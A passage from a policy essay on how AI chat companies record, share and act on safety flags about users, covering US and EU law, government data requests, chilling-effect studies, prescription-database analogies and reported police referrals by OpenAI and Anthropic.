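*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) could strengthen users' position. Police had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant, and the Supreme Court held that they needed one. It refused to apply the third-party doctrine because location records reveal so much about a person's life, and because a phone creates them without any deliberate act by its owner. A year of conversations may reveal even more, but people type them deliberately, so the comparison is weaker on the second point. The better argument for users is probably that a chat resembles an email or a private letter, as in *Warshak*, rather than a bank statement.

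A safety note makes this harder because the user didn't write it and may not know it exists. Federal law defines a communication's contents to include information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", so a note that a man "mentioned saving sleeping pills" should count as content. A bare risk score or a label such as "account under review" looks more like a business record about the customer. If courts treated it that way, police could get the company's conclusion about someone more easily than the words it was based on.

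The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it does not stop a company from giving information to police on its own initiative. When such a referral is justified is a separate question.

### How often governments ask

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, without content | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content of chats or files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
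| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI received almost twice as many requests for content in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and nearly three times as many for account details. Requests of all kinds grew elevenfold in eighteen months. Growth in ChatGPT's use probably explains part of the rise since 2024, but investigators also seem to have learned that chats are worth requesting.

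For the second half of 2025, OpenAI also reported how often it handed over user data. It disclosed content in response to 62 of the 75 requests, covering 84 accounts, and disclosed data in only one of the ten emergencies. If it complied at the same rate in early 2026, it disclosed content in about 121 cases. National security requests are counted separately, and the law lets companies report them only in broad ranges, which for OpenAI was 0 to 249.

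For a service with hundreds of millions of users, 84 accounts is a tiny number. An ordinary user has little reason to expect that police will read his chats, and critics who imply otherwise exaggerate the present risk. But that number doesn't measure how many people are affected by the fear that police will read their chats.

Anthropic notifies users when a government asks for their data, unless it believes the law forbids this or there is an emergency. People whose prescription records the DEA sought in Oregon could not expect as much notice.

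### When a lawsuit stops deletion

Private lawsuits have exposed far more chats than police have. In the largest example, a copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over millions of conversations.

The same case showed that a court can override a company's promise to delete chats. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted. The publishers argued that the logs might contain evidence of copyright infringement. OpenAI objected that it had promised users it would remove deleted chats within 30 days, but a district judge upheld the order in June. The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts but not business customers on the Enterprise plan.

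The obligation to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that the court approved in October. OpenAI resumed its usual deletion schedule but still had to hold some of the data it had already saved. Nobody in the case was looking for suicidal or violent users, but a user who deleted a conversation about a personal crisis that summer could not be sure it was gone.

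A short retention period for safety notes is open to the same risk. OpenAI may intend to delete a note after a few weeks, but if a court orders it to preserve its records, it will have to keep the note until the lawsuit ends. The surest protection is for the company to write fewer notes, or none.

Ordinary people can also try to get someone else's chats in a civil case. OpenAI (2026) says it will notify users before it discloses anything, where possible, which would give them a chance to object. An opponent can often avoid the company by asking the court to order the user to hand over their own chats. The user probably couldn't hand over a safety note they can't see, so a lawyer who wanted the note would have to request it from the company.

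### Why a note can do more damage than a transcript

Suppose police investigating a poisoning ask for the crime novelist's records. They would soon find her plot in the transcripts. A note reading "repeated interest in undetectable poisons" would take only seconds to read, but it would omit the reason for her interest.

A note is also much easier to search, because the company has already interpreted the conversation. The detective in Utah could search the records of 480 firefighters because the state had put every prescription into the same format. If he had needed to visit each pharmacy and read its files, he would probably have looked for a suspect first.

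Finally, the note is already close to an accusation, because anyone who reads it knows a company thought the nurse's question serious enough to record. US evidence rules sometimes allow a company's routine records as evidence even when they contain opinions, although a judge can exclude an untrustworthy record.

Lawyers suing the company would also want the notes. If a user hurts someone, a note would help prove that the company knew of the danger. This gives the company a reason to act on its notes, which supporters of tracking should welcome. But it may also lead the company to report people it would otherwise have left alone, or to write notes too vague to help anyone.

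A transcript is worse than a note in one respect, because it contains everything the user said. A note about the man saving up his pills leaves out what he said about his wife, his debts and his boss. Keeping the note instead protects his privacy better only if the company deletes the transcript.

### European limits

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about someone's health. The EU's highest court has held that this protection can cover sensitive facts that an organization infers from other data. It would almost certainly cover a note about suicidal thoughts.

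A company may process such information only if an exception applies. The most obvious exception is explicit consent, which is difficult to reconcile with a safety system that users can't switch off. Another covers a person's vital interests, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and someone typing about their sleeping pills is usually able to. The company might instead rely on a substantial public interest, though it would need a European or national law that provides for this.

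The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone, including those based on profiling, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Giving a user a more careful answer probably doesn't have such effects, but closing an account or calling the police could. Adding a human reviewer may not be enough to avoid the rule. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a credit score could itself count as the automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a decision might still count as automated if the reviewer nearly always followed a risk score.

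Europeans can generally ask for a copy of their data and correct mistakes in it. The novelist most needs to learn that the note exists and to add that she writes crime fiction, and these rights would let her do both if applied to safety notes. The company could refuse some requests, for example when it needs to protect another person.

The EU's AI Act adds a narrower ban, in force since February 2025, on systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. It exempts systems that support a human judgment already based on verifiable facts linked to criminal activity. Under this rule, a note that a user "seems fixated on violence" would be much harder to defend than a note that he described buying a gun to shoot a named colleague. The distinction is useful outside Europe too, because a reviewer could check only the second note.

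### What companies share through Lantern

At first, each PDMP served one state. Once each state had a database, linking them was a small further step. PDMP TTAC's *Interstate PDMP Access and Data Sharing Alignment* (2021) dates electronic sharing between states to 2010, and its *PDMP Policies and Capabilities 2024 Assessment Results* reports that 53 programs were exchanging data by 2024.

Technology companies also exchange some warnings, but mostly about content. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, runs a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist material. Thrive, a program that began in 2024, lets companies alert one another to content that breaks their rules on suicide and self-harm, without identifying the person who posted it. The Tech Coalition's Lantern program, which covers child sexual exploitation, goes further because its signals can include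 a username or email address as well as the fingerprint of an illegal image. Other members compare these signals with their own data. A signal does not prove abuse, so a member that finds a match must investigate under its own rules before acting. Companies must apply to join and sign a legal agreement, and the Tech Coalition commissioned a human rights assessment of the program.

These limits would also suit a registry of violent users, but the signals would be much less reliable. An image of child abuse is illegal whoever holds it, and its fingerprint matches the same file on every service. A sentence about killing someone could come from a murderer or a novelist. A second company that received only the novelist's email address and the label "violence" would have nothing to investigate unless she discussed her book there too. To make the signal useful, the first company would have to share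 some of the conversation, which the Lantern model avoids.

### Do people say less when someone may be watching?

Most studies of how being monitored affects users come from outside chat. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, revealed how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) compared visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the news. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the calculation, and kept declining afterwards. Other groups of articles did not show the same drop, so a general loss of interest in Wikipedia probably doesn't explain it. A change in the news about terrorism could still explain some of it.

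In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker found a smaller effect on Google searches. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get them into trouble, then tracked searches for them in 11 countries. In the United States, searches for the riskiest terms fell by a few percent. In other countries, people also searched less for terms that were merely embarrassing, including some about health.

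Both studies concern secret government surveillance, which is more alarming than a note that helps an assistant respond kindly. They also count visits and searches, which don't show whether the people who stopped seriously needed the information. The studies do show that some people change what they read when they think the state might notice, even though almost none of them would have faced consequences.

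Research on patients is closer to the case of the man with suicidal thoughts. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information to Clinicians* (Levy et al., 2018) reports on a survey of about 4,500 Americans in two online samples. In one sample, 81% had withheld relevant information from a clinician, as had 61% in the other. They mostly said they did not want to be lectured or judged. Those reasons have little to do with records, and they help explain why people confide in software.

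Fear of consequences matters more for suicide. Blanchard and Farber (2020), in *"It is never okay to talk about suicide"*, asked 66 therapy patients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly being hospitalized against their will. The study included only people who had hidden such thoughts, so it can't show how common concealment is. But these patients had chosen to see a therapist, whose notes the law protects, and they still hid the problem that most needed treatment.

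The most informative comparison comes from *Importance of Anonymity to Encourage Honest Reporting in Mental Health Screening After Combat Deployment* (Warner and colleagues, 2011), a study of a US Army brigade returning from Iraq. The soldiers completed a routine health questionnaire that went on their records, and 1,712 of them also completed an anonymous one. Depression, post-traumatic stress, suicidal thoughts and interest in getting care were two to four times as common in the anonymous answers. Both sets of answers came from the same brigade at the same point in the soldiers' lives, so the difference probably reflects what they were willing to put on record. Soldiers may have more to lose from an honest answer than most chat users do, so the effect in chat could easily be smaller.

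Users may also be more open when they believe no human is listening. In *It's only a computer* (Lucas et al., 2014), 239 people talked to a virtual interviewer on a screen. Those who believed software controlled it were less afraid to disclose things about themselves, and showed more sadness, than those who believed a person did. This suggests that fewer people would hold back if only the assistant could read its notes than if staff could read them too.

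How openly users talk to chatbots now is a poor guide to how they would react to a record. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns Toward the Use of General-Purpose LLM Chatbots for Mental Health*, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who had used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Some wrongly believed that the laws protecting what they told a therapist also covered the chatbot. Such people may be confiding only because they misunderstand the risk. They might confide less if a company told them clearly about its notes, but keeping them uninformed would be a bad way to preserve their trust.

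### How to find out for chat

A company could test this by randomly assigning volunteers different rules about who can read a safety note. It would have to follow the rule it told each person. At the end of the study, an independent team would give everyone an anonymous questionnaire, as in the Army study, asking whether they had experienced suicidal thoughts and whether they had told the assistant. This would count the people who stayed silent, which the company can't do from its own logs.

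Silence would not automatically make the notes a mistake, because they might help the remaining users enough to compensate. Let *d*₀ be the share of people with suicidal thoughts who tell the assistant when there are no notes, and *d*₁ the share who do when there are. If telling the assistant brings a benefit *b*, and a note adds *g*, the notes help overall when *d*₁(*b* + *g*) is greater than *d*₀*b*. In other words, *g*/*b* must exceed *d*₀/*d*₁ − 1. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

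| Who can read the note | Share who tell the assistant | How much more each conversation must help |
|---|---|---|
| There is no note | 60% | – |
| Only the assistant | 54% | 11% |
| The assistant and company staff | 45% | 33% |
| The assistant, staff and police | 30% | 100% |

To make up for the users who go quiet, notes that only the assistant can read must make its help about a ninth more valuable, and notes that police can also read must double its value. These figures hold if the users who go quiet would have benefited as much as everyone else. If the people in most danger are the first to stop talking, the notes must add even more value.

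The researchers would need about 1,060 people with suicidal thoughts in each group to reliably detect a fall from 60% to 54%. If one volunteer in twenty had such thoughts during the study, each group would need roughly 21,000 volunteers, which a large chat company could recruit. Volunteers probably worry less about privacy than other people, so the true fall could be larger than the one measured.

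The same study could not easily measure silence about planned violence, since few people would admit to a plan even in an anonymous questionnaire. Opponents of tracking also have a weaker argument here, because a potential attacker who stops confiding in an assistant may lose nothing that anyone wants him to have. The exception is someone who has violent thoughts but no plan to act on them and wants help getting rid of them, since he has as much reason as the suicidal man to care who reads the note.

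## What should a flag lead to?

People care who can read a record mostly because of what the reader may do with it. When a doctor looks up the man with back pain and finds his four other prescribers, she can refuse him and tell him not to come back. Or she can phone the other doctors, ask him whether he has trouble stopping, and offer him treatment. The database shows her the same list either way, so whether checking it helps him depends as much on her response as on the flag.

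### A letter to every prescriber

*Impact of a Managed Controlled-Opioid Prescription Monitoring Program on Care Coordination* (Gonzalez and Kolbasovsky, 2012) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which a New York health insurer sent doctors their patients' histories. Every three months, the researchers searched the insurer's claims for people who had obtained opioids from at least three prescribers and at least three pharmacies in that quarter. They found 754, just under 1% of the members who had filled an opioid prescription.

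The researchers randomly divided these patients into two groups. For 382 of them, the insurer wrote to everyone who had prescribed them opioids that quarter. It told them that the patient was using several prescribers and pharmacies, and enclosed a report listing each prescription with the prescriber's name and phone number. It also encouraged the prescribers to work together and gave contacts for a pharmacist, mental health services and an addiction counselor. If a patient was identified again in a later quarter, the counselor also phoned the prescribers, making 330 calls in all. Prescribers of the other 372 patients got a general letter that gave the same contacts but named no patients.

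By the twelfth month, the number of prescribers a patient used in a month had fallen by 0.24 more in the first group than in the second, so the letters and calls removed about one prescriber for every four patients. The number of pharmacies had fallen by 0.19 more and the number of prescriptions by 0.26 more. The paper also gives the differences in prescribers, pharmacies and prescriptions as 24%, 16% and 15%, respectively. Running the program took less than half of one employee's time, and no patient or prescriber complained.

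Two problems weaken this result. About 39% of the patients lost their pharmacy coverage before the year ended, leaving 462 to analyze. The two groups were also similar at six and nine months and differed only at around twelve. The researchers had expected a delay, because many doctors would wait for the next appointment and a patient whose doctor confronted him might try a new doctor first. That is plausible, but a difference that appears at only one of the later checks could more easily be due to chance.

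The insurer couldn't see prescriptions that patients paid for themselves, so some patients may have started paying cash or buying from a dealer. As *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* points out, the trial also did not measure overdoses. The trial is fairly good evidence that such letters reduce doctor shopping, but it doesn't show whether they save lives.

### Cutting patients off

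A flag can also lead a doctor to stop treating someone. In 2016, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. According to the review *Opioid deprescribing*, some policies and practices treated the guideline's suggested doses and durations as hard limits, which encouraged doctors to cut patients' opioids abruptly. The review links this to doctors ending patients' care, and to more suicides and more illegal opioid use. It also reports that checking a prescription database can strain trust between doctor and patient and leave pain undertreated.

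The evidence on suicide concerns the guideline, so it can't show how many people were harmed because a doctor looked them up. But a patient who loses his opioids overnight faces the same withdrawal whether his doctor was following a guideline or reacting to a list of prescribers. *Responsible Prescribing of Opioids for Chronic Non-Cancer Pain* warns that forcing patients off opioids can raise their risk of overdose and death. It recommends that doctors review patients flagged by a database and screen them for addiction instead of suddenly cutting them off.

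Studies of the better alternatives are small. The same review describes a trial in which 12 people with chronic pain and addiction received either a stable or a decreasing dose of buprenorphine. Over six months, those on the stable dose were more likely to stay in treatment and reported less pain. In another trial, patients who wanted to reduce their opioids got 22 weeks of support, including weekly meetings with a physician assistant. Pain interfered less with their lives than for patients who got usual care, although the difference in opioid dose between the groups was not statistically significant.

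A larger trial covered 53 clinicians and 985 of their patients. Some of the clinicians worked with a nurse who assessed patients, checked the database and helped draw up a plan. These clinicians' patients were 1.6 times as likely to have their dose reduced by a tenth or stopped, and were more likely to get the care that guidelines recommend.

None of these trials randomly assigned doctors to refuse or treat patients with the same flag, so the case for responding with help is indirect, though several findings support it. A flag does not itself make treatment available, and opening the databases did not increase the number of people in drug treatment. Patients also seem to have switched to heroin less where treatment was easier to get.

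The insurer's decision about whom to write to may be the most useful part of the New York trial for a chat company. The insurer wrote to people who already looked after the patient and could offer him something other than punishment. A chat company has no list of such people for its users. It can change its own answer, contact someone close to the user, restrict the account or call the police, and it has to decide how sure it must be before taking each step.

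### How a flag moves through OpenAI

According to OpenAI's statement of April 28, 2026, when an automated system flags a conversation or account, a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss it, treat it as low priority, decide that it breaks the rules, or pass it to colleagues for a closer look.

If a case suggests serious real-world harm, OpenAI staff investigate further and assess the overall risk using what the company calls structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." It says reviewers work within secure systems and have limited access to user information.

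It is hard to judge how well this process works in cases less obvious than the crime novelist's. The statement doesn't give the criteria, the number of cases that reach each stage or how often reviewers disagree, as they did over the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

### Responses that stop short of the police

The mildest response to a flag is a more careful answer. ChatGPT already gives one when a safety summary seems relevant, and if the flag is mistaken, the nurse only has to spend a few minutes with a drug reference.

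The next option is to offer crisis resources. ChatGPT shows local helplines, encourages people to contact a professional or someone they trust, and in the most serious cases tells them to seek emergency help. Someone who was joking can ignore these suggestions, but the man with recurring suicidal thoughts may see yet another helpline number as a polite way to end the conversation.

A message to a parent or trusted contact is a bigger step because someone else learns about the problem. OpenAI may alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager if its system and human reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent gets an email, text or push notification with only the information needed to keep the teenager safe, but can't read the conversations. Adult users have to choose their trusted contact in advance.

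This is the closest thing in chat to the insurer's letters, since it reaches someone who knows the user and may be able to help. A false alarm about an adult may lead to an awkward phone call with a friend who agreed to be contacted. A false alarm about a teenager could do much more harm, because the parent may be the reason for the distress. Parents and friends aren't doctors, so they need advice on what to do at least as much as the prescribers in New York did.

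OpenAI's plan would penalize users by ending chats that fixate on violence and pausing accounts after several such chats. A pause might give an angry user time to calm down, but it could also lock the novelist out of her notes before a deadline. OpenAI has announced pauses only for violence. They would be an especially bad response to suicidal thoughts, because they would take away something the user may rely on.

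A ban goes further, and OpenAI aims to impose one immediately when it finds a serious enough violation. A harmless user loses the chat history and perhaps a tool needed for work. Banning a dangerous user rids the company of the problem, but the user is still dangerous and the company can no longer monitor him. Bans make more sense for someone who wants help with a cyberattack than for someone who is mainly talking about his anger.

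### Over 200 referrals

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots."

Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI's announcement left out the countries and agencies involved, how many cases concerned threats against specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, and the figures for earlier quarters. If the number of referrals has risen, the reason could be more threats, more users or the looser criteria that OpenAI adopted around the time of the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Without outcomes, we also can't tell whether the referrals prevented dozens of attacks or frightened dozens of people who had made a bad joke.

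OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 covering July to December 2026, with others to follow every six months. It is supposed to include anonymized examples, policy changes and "relevant data," but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically. For now, OpenAI's evidence that referrals work consists of links to two news stories, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil.

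### The farmer in Espírito Santo

Police in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo arrested a 36-year-old farmer in June 2026 after a warning from OpenAI. Investigators allege that he looked up poisons and considered hiring a gunman, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito de planejar matar* (2026). The alleged target was his eight-year-old son. Bahia Notícias' *Pai é preso após usar ChatGPT para planejar assassinato do próprio filho* reports that the arrest took place on June 19, one day before he planned to kill the boy.

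OpenAI sent the information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. According to Rijo's summary of the news story OpenAI linked to, the man had discussed his plans over two months and had also talked about attacking police officers. After 54 days in custody, he went home on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

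If the allegations are true, the referral may well have saved a child's life, and few people would object to the 54 days. His release doesn't show that he was harmless, since he still has to wear the bracelet. But if the lawyer is right about the replies, investigators got only half of the conversation. A question about poison reads differently when the assistant has just offered to help plot a thriller than when it has just urged the user to call someone. Diniz (2026), in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, reports that experts question the limits of this kind of evidence and stress that the full context is important.

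BBC Mundo's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a su hijo* presents the case as a question about what should happen when a chatbot identifies a threat before anyone has committed a crime. If the alleged planning took two months, a company that connected the conversations might have recognized the threat sooner or with more certainty. The published accounts don't establish whether OpenAI relied on a pattern across conversations or on one explicit message near the end.

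### Anthropic's referrals

News reports from late 2026 describe three referrals by Anthropic. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the first two. On a Friday in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told a local news site that he had been joking. Police had not arrested him when the site published its story on September 4.

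Six weeks after the first case, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and the company's reviewers read them and reported her. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that deputies arrested her at home, and Wilkins reports that she was charged with a second-degree felony. The sheriff said she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

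In the third case, a South Korean man in his forties became annoyed with Claude's answers on November 24 and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters. *Korean police visit man's home after bomb threats made on Claude* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic immediately told the FBI, which asked the Korean police for help. The police traced the man through his IP address and searched his apartment on December 2, with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives, and the man reportedly told them, "I was just swearing at it as a joke."

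The police said they had ended the investigation at the scene, but Moon adds that they were still considering whether the man could be charged over a threat made only to a chatbot. An AFP report published in New Vision the next day, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026), describes the case as closed.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose user information in emergencies involving a risk of death or serious injury. The Korean search came eight days after the threat. If the man had been about to act, the search would have been far too late, although the delay seems to have arisen after Anthropic made its report.

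These cases can't show whether most referrals are false alarms, because reporters are more likely to hear about a raid over a joke than about a quiet visit that ended with someone getting treatment. All three users made explicit threats, which Anthropic could have noticed without tracking anyone across conversations. A longer history might still have helped the reviewers decide. The woman's message about a new gun was more alarming because of what she had written the night before, and the Korean man's earlier chats might have shown that he often swore at Claude.

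Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal in July that it follows concerning behavior over time "through a person-of-interest process," according to The American Prospect. Several people involved in incidents it reported to police were already on its security team's list. Anthropic has reason to be careful, since guards stopped a man in its lobby who had said that an executive would be killed. But in two of the three cases the company was judging a threat against itself, which is a good reason for someone else to check its decisions.

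Brinsa's complaint is that Anthropic's policies explain what it may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or by what threshold. He doesn't argue that the company should have stayed silent. Companies also have more reason to fear a missed attack, which may lead to dozens of lawsuits, than a needless search in another country, which leads to a few days of bad publicity. *Opioid deprescribing* describes a similar problem in medicine, where oversight and fear of wrongdoing have reduced the number of clinicians who treat people who use opioids.

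### How sure should a company be?

One threshold can't serve for every response, because the right threshold depends on how much good and harm the response does. Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is really dangerous, *B* the good that a response does if he is, and *C* the harm it does if he isn't. The response is worth making when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*B* + *C*). These figures for possible violence are invented, and one unit is the harm of a single needlessly guarded answer.

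| Response | Harm if the user is harmless | Good if the user is dangerous | How likely the danger must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| More careful answer | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Ban | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Referral to police | 250 | 1,000 | 20% |

In the earlier invented example of a rare danger, a single flag was correct 0.9% of the time. By these figures, such a flag would justify only a more careful answer.

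A ban needs the most certainty here, even though a referral is graver, because a ban alone does so little to stop an attack. If it also makes a dangerous user harder to find, it could do no good or even cause harm, and then no amount of certainty would justify it as a way to prevent an attack. A company might still reasonably ban the user because it doesn't want to help him, but it shouldn't count that as protecting his victims. A company sure enough to ban someone for planning violence would usually have reason to consider calling the police as well.

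The calculation has a serious weakness. A threshold of 20% would let a company send police to four harmless people for every dangerous one. Many people would find that unfair to the four, even if the total benefit outweighed the total harm. Police searches can also go badly wrong, particularly if the person is armed or mentally ill. Anyone who gives these objections weight will want a higher threshold for referrals than the formula produces.

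### Safeguards for each response

Prescription databases generally have some of the protections a flagged user would need, but their rules vary by state.

| Safeguard | Prescription databases | Chat flags |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | A doctor reads the record before deciding | OpenAI's staff review flagged accounts; a model writes the safety summaries |
| Notice | Patients often don't learn who has searched their record | A user learns of a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to see a safety summary |
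| Correction | Many states let patients request their record and have errors fixed | OpenAI describes no way to correct a safety summary |
| Appeal | The program offers no appeal against a doctor's refusal | OpenAI reviews appeals against its enforcement decisions |
| Expiry | Some states delete old entries, after periods that differ | Safety summaries last for an unspecified "limited time" |
| Outside audit | Researchers can study effects through insurance and death records, but can't fully check NarxCare's scores | OpenAI has promised only its own report |

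The databases do best on correction, because a pharmacy can check an entry against its own files, and worst on appeal. If the man with back pain goes to another doctor, that doctor will see the same list. A commercial score makes appeal even harder, because a patient who proves that every entry is accurate still can't show that the formula misjudged him.

When a flag only makes the assistant answer more carefully, light safeguards are enough, and having a person review every note would be impractical. The notes should still have a published expiry date, and users should be able to see and explain them. Outsiders should test how often the notes make the assistant withhold harmless help. They could also test the effects of crisis resources, including whether people stop talking after seeing them repeatedly.

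Before a company contacts a parent or friend, a person should read the conversation, and the user should know in advance what could trigger a message. If the user is a teenager, the reviewer also needs to check whether the parent might be part of the danger. If so, it would be better to contact a child protection service or a counselor.

Users whose accounts are paused or banned should get an explanation and a quick appeal. OpenAI says it reviews appeals "to confirm the outcome," but doesn't say whether a new reviewer does this. Someone new should review the appeal, because a person who misread the novelist's questions once is likely to misread them again. If the original flag was wrong, the appeal should also remove it. Otherwise it could count against her the next time, much as an uncorrected pharmacy error stays in the record that a patient's doctors see.

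Referrals to police need the strongest safeguards, because no appeal can undo a search or an arrest. At least two people should agree to each referral, one of them trained in assessing threats. The company should also send police enough of the conversation, including the assistant's replies, for them to judge it themselves. In the San Francisco case, according to The American Prospect, Anthropic refused to show officers the messages, citing its internal policy. This protected the man's privacy, but the police had to rely on the company's interpretation of what he wrote. A short excerpt with nothing cut from it would mislead police less than a summary, while revealing less than a full history.

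The company should tell the user about the referral once doing so would no longer endanger anyone or spoil an investigation. It should also ask the police what they found. If they conclude there was no danger, the company should correct its record and tell any agency that received the warning, so that the Korean man's joke doesn't come up when he next applies for a visa.

An outside auditor could then examine a random sample of cases from every stage, including those that reviewers dismissed. Checking only referrals would reveal false alarms but miss threats that staff had read and dismissed. The auditor would have to read private conversations, so the sample should be small and the auditor should be bound by strict confidentiality. A few hundred cases a year would be enough for a rough estimate of how often reviewers are wrong about ordinary flags.
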